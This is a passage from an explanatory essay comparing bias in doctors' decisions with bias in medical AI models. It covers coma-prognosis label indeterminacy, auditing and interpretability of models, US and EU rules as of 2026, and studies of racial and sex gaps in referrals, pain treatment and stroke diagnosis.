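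Some of the gap comes from how the researchers turned the experts' answers into numbers. They used the top of each range, so "1% to 5%" became 5%, which raised the predictions of the expert-based models. But models that didn't use the experts' answers also disagreed. For 202 patients, the model that assumed no recovery predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less, while the one that copied outcomes from similar patients predicted more than 10%.

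Schoeffer and colleagues call this problem label indeterminacy, meaning that some of the true labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in rests on assumptions that are arbitrary or impossible to verify. Developers normally choose between models by comparing predictions with outcomes. Here they can do that only for patients with known outcomes, and the models perform equally well on those patients. They also can't assume that the best model for those patients is the best for the others, because doctors usually withdrew treatment from patients who seemed worse. More records of the same kind would not help, since every new withdrawal adds another unknown outcome.

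In a follow-up published in August 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, trained neural networks on both kinds of evidence. The networks minimised

L = L_known + λ × L_expert.

L_known is the penalty for wrong predictions about 1,068 patients with known outcomes. L_expert is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the experts' average estimates for 1,429 other patients. λ sets how much weight the experts' estimates get. The researchers could also give extra weight to known poor outcomes.

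For patients whose outcomes were unknown, the predictions of a network trained only on known outcomes were much more optimistic than the experts', by an average of 41 percentage points. Giving heavy weight in training to the experts' estimates and to known poor outcomes cut the gap to 5 points. But the network that agreed best with the experts made far too pessimistic predictions for patients who recovered. Among patients with known outcomes, the AUC was 0.88 for both networks, but the average squared error rose from 0.12 to 0.41. Predicting the group's overall recovery rate of 68% for every one of these patients would have given an error of about 0.22.

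Part of this conflict may come from the networks' limited data, which included each patient's age, first heart rhythm and early responses but not the EEGs and scans that the experts saw. Shen and colleagues stress that agreement with the experts does not make a prediction correct.

### Patients whose treatment continued

Goetze and colleagues observed outcomes that the experts could only estimate. They followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after their arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered with moderate disability at worst. Sixteen patients had two or more bad signs by day 14, and none of them recovered well. The signs were less reliable in the first week, and one of 15 patients with at least two bad signs did recover. Because the numbers are small, finding no recoveries among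 16 patients is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%.

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues studied more patients in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025). They took 497 people from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment for neurological reasons after the recommended 72 hours. They matched as many as they could with similar patients in South Korea and Italy whose treatment had continued. Among the 202 matched Korean and Italian patients with at least two signs of a poor prognosis, none had a good outcome at six months, and 37 were alive with severe disability. Doctors who wait 72 hours and require at least two such signs therefore seem unlikely to withdraw treatment from someone who would have recovered well.

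But only 61% of the withdrawals met that standard. When the researchers matched patients regardless of how many bad signs they had, 18% of the Korean patients and 26% of the Italian patients had good outcomes, compared with 0.3% of those whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. This is the strongest evidence that doctors' forecasts kept some patients from recovering. It isn't conclusive, because doctors may have withdrawn treatment for reasons that the records don't show, such as other serious illness. Also, when the researchers matched patients from the whole trials with Korean and Italian patients, good outcomes were about equally common, at 31% to 32%, so any loss was small relative to the whole group, or other differences between the hospitals offset it.

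Evidence from hospitals that wait longer before withdrawing treatment is reassuring. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a centre that usually observed patients for at least seven days. Its doctors followed patients who had stayed on treatment despite poor findings, and saw no unexpected late recoveries. Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early, and found that their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care. They then trained a model on 74 of the 101 patients whose treatment had continued, using only those with complete data. The model predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 early-withdrawal patients with complete data, but it had to extrapolate because few of the patients it was trained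 on had such bad test results.

### Race, sex and insurance

The expert review can't show whether doctors are more pessimistic about some racial groups, because the hospital's records of race were too unreliable to use. *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders* (Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined a related decision in 93,843 American patients who had survived a cardiac arrest in hospital. Within 72 hours, 37.4% of White patients had an order telling staff not to restart their heart if it stopped again, compared with 33.2% of Hispanic patients and 32.7% of Black patients. After adjustment for illness and other factors, the odds of having such an order were 27% lower for Black patients than for White patients. Fewer Black patients survived to leave hospital (33.7% against 39.0% of White patients), but early orders can't explain this gap, because Black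 patients had them less often.

Evidence on withdrawal itself comes partly from conditions other than cardiac arrest. In *Insurance Type and Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Critically Injured Trauma Patients*, withdrawal happened at 0.69 times the rate for Black patients as for White patients, and at 1.57 times the rate for uninsured patients as for privately insured ones. The rate did not differ between men and women. *Association of gender to outcome after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* also found no clear difference by sex. Among the patients who died, 81% of women and 76% of men did so after withdrawal. For severe brain injuries, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* found inconsistent evidence on income and insurance, all of it from the United States.

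None of these studies separates the effect of a doctor's forecast from that of a family's wishes. Raymond-King and colleagues suggest that culture, religion and mistrust of the health system affect decisions about resuscitation. It is unclear which group is worse off, since continued treatment can lead to recovery or just prolong dying.

These differences would still affect a model. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment sooner from uninsured patients than from equally ill insured ones, and a developer counts every death as proof that the patient could not have recovered. The model would then underestimate uninsured patients' chances of recovery. It would also underestimate White patients' chances relative to Black patients' if doctors withdraw treatment more often from White patients in the same condition. The model would harm the group whose treatment doctors withdrew sooner or more often,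 which may not be the group that receives worse care in general.

### What a model would inherit

Hiding a new model's predictions from doctors during testing doesn't solve the problem. Mertens and colleagues describe a trial of machine learning on EEG recordings in which the treating doctor never sees the model's output. The doctor relies on an older test, which wrongly indicates that the patient can't recover, and withdraws treatment. If the model made the same mistake, the trial counts the patient's death as a correct prediction.

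This supports the critics of medical models. The model built on the assumption that every withdrawal was correct gave 52% of the patients with unknown outcomes a 1% or lower chance of recovery, compared with 30% for the model that left those patients out. A doctor who saw only the prediction and an AUC of 0.925 could not tell that the difference came from an assumption. The precise number would look like independent evidence, but it would reflect earlier doctors' pessimism.

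But the doctors' decisions created the loop, and hospitals would still have it if they banned every model. Doctors' disagreements are also hard to see in ordinary practice, and revealing them at one hospital took more than 1,000 hours of experts' time. With models, researchers could change one assumption at a time and count the patients whose forecasts changed. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that software could show doctors how much experts disagreed about similar patients, or how much a prediction depends on the developers' choices. For the 323 patients for whom the models gave conflicting predictions, a doctor would then see a range from 1% or less to more than 10% instead of a single figure.

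## Whether a doctor's reasoning is easier to inspect than a model's

A doctor can give a reason for a decision, but a neural network can contain millions of adjustable numbers, and even its developers can't tell by reading them why it rated one patient as riskier than another. Critics of medical AI treat this as an important advantage for doctors, because it is hard to challenge a biased decision without knowing what it was based on. But inspection can also mean finding out whether thousands of decisions follow an unfair pattern, or correcting that pattern. Doctors' reasons help mainly with explaining single decisions, and even there they are less informative than they seem.

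### Explaining one decision

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. When a doctor explains why she sent a patient home, she mentions a few beliefs and aims, such as that the pain sounded like reflux and that she wanted to avoid an invasive test. This may justify the decision, but it doesn't describe the mental process that produced it. Critics often want an account of a model's inner workings, though no doctor could give such an account of her own brain. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

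People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people were less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders were present. The psychologists asked the participants, both subtly and bluntly, why they had not helped. The participants kept denying that the other people had made any difference.

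Another experiment shows how an honest reason can conceal a bias. White students at Princeton interviewed Black and white applicants, sitting further from the Black applicants and spending less time with them. In a second round, interviewers treated some students in this cooler way and others more warmly. Observers thought the students treated coolly answered worse. An interviewer who rejected one of them could truthfully have blamed the poor answers without noticing that his own manner had helped to cause them. A doctor who hurries a conversation may likewise hear about fewer symptoms and then reason faultlessly from what she heard. Neither experiment involved doctors making diagnoses, so they don't show how often this happens in a clinic.

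Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on why people demand explanations from algorithms but not from judges, recruiters or doctors. The researchers think people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. Some philosophers conclude that hospitals should judge a model much as they judge a drug, by testing whether it works for a specific purpose.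 In their view, rejecting an accurate model because it is hard to explain could lead to avoidable deaths.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends models that people can understand against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". An often-cited case supports this defence. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models did, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma.

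Defenders of opaque models rightly point out that the network was good at predicting how likely patients were to die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use those predictions to answer a different question. But comparing the predictions with past deaths would not have exposed the danger, because the predictions were accurate. Someone had to notice the odd result for asthma or run a trial of the model in use. The difficulty of finding such dangers is a better argument for interpretable models than the claim that doctors are transparent.

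Software can also produce approximate explanations of an opaque model's answers, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected them. But the model may rely on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, in which case nobody can check whether a readable explanation describes it accurately. Reasons that a doctor constructs after making a decision have a similar weakness.

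Questioning a doctor can still improve a decision in ways that studying a highlighted image does not, even if the reasons she gives are not what led her to it. A colleague can ask whether she considered a blood clot, point to a result she overlooked, and persuade her to change her mind. She may also know why a patient is an exception, as the doctors in the heart-attack study sometimes did when they had seen an electrocardiogram that the model lacked.

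### Testing for a pattern

A single explanation is rarely enough to show whether a decision was biased. A doctor who sends home a woman with chest pain might have done the same for a man with the same symptoms. To find out, an investigator has to look at many patients, which is much easier to do with a model.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the only way to find out what a complex algorithm will do is to run it, but they argue that investigators don't need to read its code. They distinguish two programs. The trainer takes past cases, an outcome to predict and a list of permitted inputs, and produces the screener, which scores new cases. People choose what goes into the trainer, and an investigator can examine those choices, including whether the outcome was a sensible one, which was the decisive question for the cost-based score. The investigator can also change the outcome, the inputs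 or the training procedure one at a time, retrain the model, and measure how much each contributes to a gap between groups. Any remaining gap comes from differences that existed before anyone built the model.

The investigator can also test the screener directly. In a counterfactual audit, she runs a case, changes only the patient's recorded race or sex, and runs it again. She can't do this with a doctor, who would remember the case and probably guess the purpose of the question, but she could give different versions of the case to different doctors. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with employers in Boston and Chicago, using invented CVs that differed only in whether the name sounded white or African American. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more replies. This is good evidence of discrimination among these employers, but it can't establish that a particular employer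 discriminated against a particular applicant.

Testing one doctor through her real decisions is slow. Suppose she orders a stress test for 40% of men with certain symptoms and 30% of women with the same symptoms. An investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of patients needed of each sex is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353,

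where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two probabilities. If the doctor sees two such men and two such women a week, this will take more than three years, and the men and women may still differ in ways that the records don't show. With a model, the investigator can take 1,000 stored records, change the sex in each one, and have the answer the same day. Every change in a score comes from the input she changed. Only language models complicate this, because they can answer the same case differently each time, so she would have to repeat each version.

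A model can pass this test and still be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a model with no information about race may still use something that correlates with it. Suppose a model ignores race and adds two points to a patient's risk score for each earlier hospital visit. Two patients are equally ill, but one has made five visits and the other only two, because she has trouble getting appointments. Her score will be six points lower, and changing her recorded race will not alter it. If patients of her race generally find it harder to get appointments, the model will underestimate the risk for the group as a whole.

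An investigator has to compare predictions with outcomes in each group to find this kind of bias. Rerunning a model can't reveal outcomes that nobody knows, such as whether a coma patient would have recovered if treatment had continued.

She also needs the model itself. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store the training data and every other component. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some owners retrain their systems so often that they may not keep every version, and then nobody can reconstruct the one that scored a particular person.

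Even a complete audit of the model can miss bias in how people use it. Grote and Keeling describe an online experiment by Green and Chen in which people saw an algorithm's risk scores for criminal defendants and then gave their own estimates. Participants tended to raise the risk for Black defendants and lower it for white ones. If clinicians did something similar, a hospital could detect it by storing each score next to the doctor's decision and checking which patients' scores doctors overrode.

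### Correcting the pattern

Zerilli and colleagues argue that bias is usually harder to remove from people than from models. Racial prejudice often has an emotional source such as fear, so evidence alone may not overcome it. A model's bias more often comes from its data, which developers can change. If a face-recognition system fails for Asian faces because its training set contained few of them, adding more Asian faces should help. But more data won't help if the records reflect prejudiced decisions. Developers then need a better label to train the model on, and for some medical questions none exists.

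Once somebody finds a model's mistake, one update can correct it at every hospital that uses the model. Until then, a second opinion from the same model won't protect patients from the error. Suppose each doctor has a 30% chance of missing a certain patient's illness. If two doctors err independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If a model misses it, a second hospital that runs the same model on the same record will miss it too. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the real figure would be above 9%, but a second doctor still offers some protection.

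### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out and rejects an argument from Zerilli and colleagues. Its two premises are that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Someone could accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion. If developers can easily make a model more transparent than a doctor, the doctor's opacity is no reason not to do so.

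Philosophers who defend a stricter standard for machines hold that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Engineers can examine and change a program's design in ways that nobody can with a brain. Engineers also bear more responsibility for what their program does than for what another person decides.

Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and the control software pushed it down. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design depended heavily on a single sensor, so that engineers could change it. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, which is roughly how people explain each other's actions, would not have helped. In the same way, learning that a patient got a low score because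 she had made few hospital visits is less useful than learning that the developers chose cost as the label.

People can inspect a model more thoroughly than a mind. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as a reason to use models, while proponents of a stricter standard take it as a reason to demand more of them. A hospital could do both by accepting a model whose individual scores nobody can explain, provided that the developer discloses the label, the training data and the error rates for each group, and lets others run the model.

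The remaining dispute is over whether to ban opaque models altogether. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, and object only to requiring more detail than people give for their own decisions.

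Responsibility is another reason to treat doctors and machines differently. A doctor who discriminates can lose her job or be sued. A model can't be punished, but the law can hold the people who build it or use it responsible. American law mostly places that responsibility on the user.

### What auditors can see in December 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare. According to *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026), a 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patients. The rule covers AI models as well as calculators, flowcharts and equations, even those on paper. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

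The rule was still in force in October 2026, but it requires providers to identify only tools that use one of the listed traits, which would leave out the model that relied on earlier hospital visits. It is unsettled whether the general ban covers such a model. The government has also told its agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent. Bias in a model usually takes this form, since software has no intentions. The rule also places its duties on the providers who use a tool, and they may know little about how its developer built it.

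Liability may lead doctors to avoid a tool instead of checking it. Luan and colleagues analysed this possibility mathematically. Leaving out fees and other costs, their reasoning works as follows. Let b be the benefit of the right treatment, q the doctor's confidence in her own choice, ρ the model's accuracy for a disadvantaged group, and ℓ the cost to her of following a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group. Using the model is worthwhile for her only if

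b(ρ − q) > ℓ(1 − ρ).

If the model is right 80% of the time and the doctor is 70% confident without it, she will stop using it for these patients once ℓ exceeds half of b. She will keep using it for other patients, for whom she faces no such liability. If liability rises further, the developer has more reason to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group, and doctors may start using the model for those patients again. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured whether the rule has had this effect.

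A separate federal requirement gives hospitals information about some of these tools, but it is about to end. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 facts about the tool since January 2025, including who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performs. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the federal office for health information technology, removes both requirements on 28 December 2026. The office scaled back its original plan for changing the certification programme, Landi reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026), but it still removed these provisions.

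The office's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the main readers had always been the staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good objection, because those staff are best placed to look for a pattern. Nonalgorithmic adds that the FDA does not review many of these tools as medical devices, so the non-discrimination rule will be their only remaining federal safeguard. The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but Luan and colleagues note that many reached the market with little or no published clinical evaluation.

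Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying, with a separate approach for small hospitals and those that serve poor patients. Large hospitals will probably find it easier to insist on such terms. But even the full list of 31 facts was only the developer's description of the model, and hospitals and researchers did not get a copy to rerun.

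People can learn a lot about a system from records of how staff use it, even without access to its code. Medicare is testing AI-assisted decisions on whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Nonalgorithmic took these figures from coverage of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had obtained through a lawsuit. The figures don't compare groups of patients, but adding each patient's race and sex to the records would allow such a comparison.

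The European Union's AI Act goes further for AI in medical devices that need outside certification, which it treats as high-risk. Makers must check their training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and log the system's operation. The Act gives regulators, but not patients or independent researchers, the power to demand the documentation and the data, and in some circumstances the source code. As passed in 2024, it gave makers of these devices until August 2027 to comply. European data-protection law also gives people safeguards against decisions that a machine makes alone, but these seldom help in a hospital where a doctor makes the final decision.

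Medical models can therefore be audited, in principle, in ways that doctors cannot. Developers can run every test described here, and a hospital can run some of them if it has good records and a contract that allows it. Outside researchers usually need the developer or a hospital to cooperate. Without that help, they may find a commercial model no easier to inspect than a doctor, whose decisions are at least partly documented in the patient's record.

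## How much bias has been measured in doctors' decisions

Researchers have two main ways to look for bias in doctors' decisions. In a vignette experiment, they give doctors a short invented case and vary the patient's race or sex at random. They also search hospital records for patients with similar problems who received different care.

### Actors with chest pain

The best-known vignette experiment, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999), used videos of eight actors, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). The actors wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts. The researchers also varied the type of chest pain, the risk factors and the stress-test result, which gave 144 versions of the patient. At two medical conferences, 720 primary-care doctors each watched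 one version, saw a positive stress test, and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation. They knew that the study was about clinical decisions but not that it was about race and sex.

The doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. The rates for White and Black patients happened to be the same two numbers. The paper reported each gap as an odds ratio of 0.6. Odds are the share of patients whom doctors referred divided by the share whom they didn't, so

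odds ratio = (84.7 / 15.3) ÷ (90.6 / 9.4) = 5.5 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 0.6.

Newspapers misread this as meaning that Black patients and women were 40% less likely to get a referral, and California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* bulletin repeated the figure that February. Black patients and women were actually about 7% less likely to get one (84.7 ÷ 90.6 = 0.93). An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is uncommon, below about 10% according to *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, and here doctors referred almost nine patients in ten. *Misunderstandings about the effects of race and sex on physicians' referrals* (Schwartz and colleagues, 1999) addressed the error in July, after the White House had held meetings about the study. California Healthline reported that the journal's editors accepted responsibility and conceded that the evidence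 of racism and sexism "was overstated".

The averages also hid the fact that only Black women were referred less often. Doctors referred about 79% of them, compared with about 91% of White men, Black men and White women. Adjusting for how likely the doctors thought heart disease was, or for their impressions of the patient's personality, did not remove this gap. Schulman told reporters that every patient's symptoms justified a referral, which suggests that the doctors were undertreating Black women rather than overtreating everyone else.

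The size of the gap is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 25 points. The test of whether race and sex acted in combination narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.06). Only two actresses played the Black women, so doctors may have reacted to something about one of them other than her race. At an earlier step, the same doctors had recommended a stress test for 97.8% of the Black patients and 93.3% of the White ones.

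### False beliefs about pain

*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 222 White American medical students and residents (doctors still in training). Each read about a Black patient and a White patient, one with a broken ankle and the other with a kidney stone. The names and notes made each patient's race clear. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a painkiller. The researchers counted a narcotic as correct because at least eight of ten experienced physicians had chosen one for each case. The trainees then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of which were false, such as that Black people have thicker skin.

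On average, the trainees did not rate Black patients' pain lower than White patients' or recommend less accurate treatment for it. But those who accepted more of the false statements than most (one standard deviation above the average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient. Trainees who accepted fewer than most rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and recommended the right treatment about equally often for both patients.

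The experiment is better known for finding that half of the trainees endorsed a false belief. That half includes anyone who called at least one of the 11 false statements possibly, probably or definitely true, and "possibly" is a low threshold. The average trainee accepted 12% of the statements. Third-year students (5%) and residents (7%) accepted fewer than first-year students (15%), though a quarter of the residents still thought Black skin might be thicker than white skin.

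Later accounts have overstated the result. The review *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* describes White trainees as more likely to believe that Black patients have smaller brains and to rate them as feeling less pain. In the experiment, no more than 2% of any year group agreed with the statement about brains, and the average pain ratings did not differ.

The finding about treatment is also fragile, because it fell just short of significance when the researchers reran the analysis with two other standard statistical models. The researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, so trainees who held them may have differed in other ways, such as how much they had studied. Only 28 of the 222 trainees were residents, so the experiment is weak evidence about experienced doctors. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, had earlier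 found that nurses and nursing students assumed Black people feel less pain. Their further experiments suggested that people were responding to perceived status and privilege rather than to race itself.

### What one doctor writes and another reads

Doctors can also pick up an attitude from a colleague's notes. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. According to ECRI's *Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, one note called him "narcotic dependent" and mentioned that his girlfriend was sitting on his bed with her shoes on. The other described his medication in clinical terms and mentioned only that his girlfriend was there.

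Readers of the stigmatising note scored about five points lower on a scale of attitudes towards the patient from 7 to 35. The residents among them also chose less intensive pain treatment, scoring about 0.6 points lower on a scale from 2 to 7. A correction published in 2019 changed the average pain treatment scores from 5.56 and 6.22 to 4.7 and 5.3, but the difference between the notes stayed about the same.

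This experiment tested the effect of wording, which creates a racial gap only if staff write stigmatising notes more often about one group, as they apparently do. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising words about diabetes, drug use or chronic pain in one of every 40 hospital admission notes, and more often when the patient was Black. But if each of those notes lowered treatment by 0.6 points, the average across all patients would fall by only 0.015. The true share of such notes is probably higher, because the researchers searched for a short list of words. Even so, stigmatising notes could do real harm to a few patients while explaining little of the overall gap in care.

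### Unconscious attitudes and actual decisions

Many researchers suspect the cause is implicit bias, meaning associations people hold without being aware of them. They usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs, say, White or Black faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers* (2017) reviewed 37 studies, 31 of which found a bias among healthcare staff in favour of White or lighter-skinned people.

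The link to treatment is much weaker. Fourteen of those studies compared the test scores with decisions about vignettes or simulated patients. Six found that staff with more implicit bias treated or regarded the groups more unequally, and eight found no significant association. Only two studies looked at real clinical outcomes, and their results conflicted. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias* (Dehon, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) applied narrower criteria and found nine studies of physicians, with a total of 1,910 participants. Two reported a link between test scores and decisions, and the reviewers rated the evidence from both as low in quality. In one, residents with an implicit preference for White people were more likely to give clot-dissolving drugs to White heart-attack patients but not to Black ones.

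Dehon and colleagues went a little too far in concluding that implicit bias does not appear to affect clinical decisions. The studies averaged about 200 physicians each, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. They also test whether doctors with higher implicit-bias scores treat patients more unequally than doctors with lower scores. If every doctor had the same bias, the scores could not predict differences in how doctors treat patients, but Black patients would still get worse care. The reviews do rule out using a hospital's implicit-bias test results to measure how biased its treatment is.

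Implicit bias is more consistently associated with how doctors talk to patients. In all seven studies of real consultations in the 2017 review, staff with stronger bias communicated worse. But *The Relationship of Patient Ethnicity/Race to Physician-Patient Communication* (2025), which covers 79 studies, reports that about three-quarters of analyses found no difference in communication by the patient's ethnicity. A few found that doctors communicated better with Black and Hispanic patients than with White patients.

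Expectations about a patient's behaviour may also matter. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals*, another review, describes a study in which physicians expected a Black patient to take HIV-prevention medicine less reliably than a White patient, and were less willing to discuss the medicine with him. It also describes a vignette study that varied patients' weight and sex. General practitioners expected obese men to follow advice less well, but their treatment decisions did not differ.

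### Gaps in hospital records

Gaps in real pain treatment are often larger than those measured with the vignettes. Hoffman and colleagues cite studies comparing racial groups, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarises a study of women and men in emergency care.

| Treatment | Patients compared | Share who received it |
|---|---|---|
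| Painkiller for a broken limb in an emergency department | Black and White | 57% and 74% |
| Recommended level of medication for cancer pain | Minority and non-minority | 35% and 50% |
| Any painkiller in an emergency department | Women and men | 60% and 67% |
| Opioid in an emergency department | Women and men | 45% and 56% |

In the fracture study, Black and White patients reported similar pain, and the women and men in emergency care had similar pain scores, so differences in reported pain can't easily explain these gaps. Doctors may have discounted what some patients told them. In another study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients, compared with the patients' own ratings.

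A gap in opioid prescribing can also mean that doctors gave White patients too many opioids. Hoffman and colleagues think both overprescribing for White patients and underprescribing for Black patients contribute. The cancer figures are more informative because World Health Organization guidelines set out what each patient should have received. By that standard, doctors undertreated patients in both groups, but they undertreated minority patients more often.

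*Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* reviews a study that found a similar gap in heart procedures. After adjustment, women's odds of having a coronary angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) were 34% lower than men's. The difference in probability is likely to be smaller, as it was in the experiment with actors, because many of these patients have the procedure.

Prejudice among White doctors does not seem to be enough to explain the racial gap in treatment. In a 2001 study of heart-attack patients, White doctors offered catheterisation to 45.7% of White patients and 38.4% of Black patients, according to California Healthline's *Doctor's Race Unrelated to Disparities in Cardiac Care*. For Black doctors, the figures were 49.6% and 38.2%. Black doctors may have learned the same habits as White ones, or the gap may have causes outside the consultation. Black and White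 patients were equally likely to be alive three years later, so it is unclear whether the extra procedures helped anyone live longer.

### How one missing variable can undo a finding

A dispute about newborn deaths shows how easily medical records can mislead. In 2020, Greenwood and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million births in Florida and found that Black babies were more likely to survive if the doctor in charge of their care was Black. Their extra risk of death compared with White babies was about half as large under Black doctors. Many people took this as evidence that White doctors gave Black babies worse care.

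Borjas and VerBruggen reanalysed the data in 2024 and added one variable for whether the baby weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. The original analysis had adjusted for many common diagnoses but not for this. Very small babies are far more likely to die, and Black babies with White doctors were more often very small. With this variable included, the apparent benefit of having a Black doctor shrank substantially and in many versions of the analysis was no longer statistically significant.

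A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of very small babies and 0.2% of all other babies die, regardless of who treats them. White doctors treat 10,000 Black babies, of whom 300 are very small, and about 79 die. Black doctors treat another 10,000 Black babies, of whom 100 are very small, and about 40 die. The death rate is about twice as high under White doctors, even though both groups of doctors give the same care.

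The reanalysis removes a reason to think that doctors treat babies unequally, but it does not show that they treat all babies equally. Birth weight was a sound choice of variable because, unlike a triage score, it is fixed before staff make any decisions about the newborn.

Differences between hospitals can mislead in the same way. Suppose one hospital gives painkillers to 80% of its fracture patients and another to 60%, with no difference by race at either. If 70% of White patients go to the first hospital and 70% of Black patients to the second, 74% of White patients and 66% of Black patients will get painkillers. This disparity is real and may well be unjust, but no doctor has treated two patients differently because of race. Records also seldom show whether a patient declined treatment, which is one reason the racial differences in withdrawing life support were so hard to interpret. In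 *Theory vs. Evidence*, a sceptical essay on unconscious bias in medicine, Justman (2025) accepts that the disparities are well documented but argues that their causes are less clear, since investigators often had no access to clinical or socioeconomic information.

### Missed strokes in Florida

Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, made one of the most careful attempts to isolate the doctor's part. They studied strokes because a patient whose stroke is missed usually gets worse and soon returns to hospital, so researchers can work out that the first visit was for a stroke. Their main sample was 1,368,560 emergency visits in Florida in 2016 by adults with symptoms that a stroke can cause.

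Doctors missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in other patients. The gap remained after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and insurance. Almost all of it came from doctors' decisions about which brain scans to order. Black patients with strokes were 11.5 percentage points less likely to get the scans that the stroke protocol calls for. Among patients with adequate scans, doctors missed strokes about equally often in both groups.

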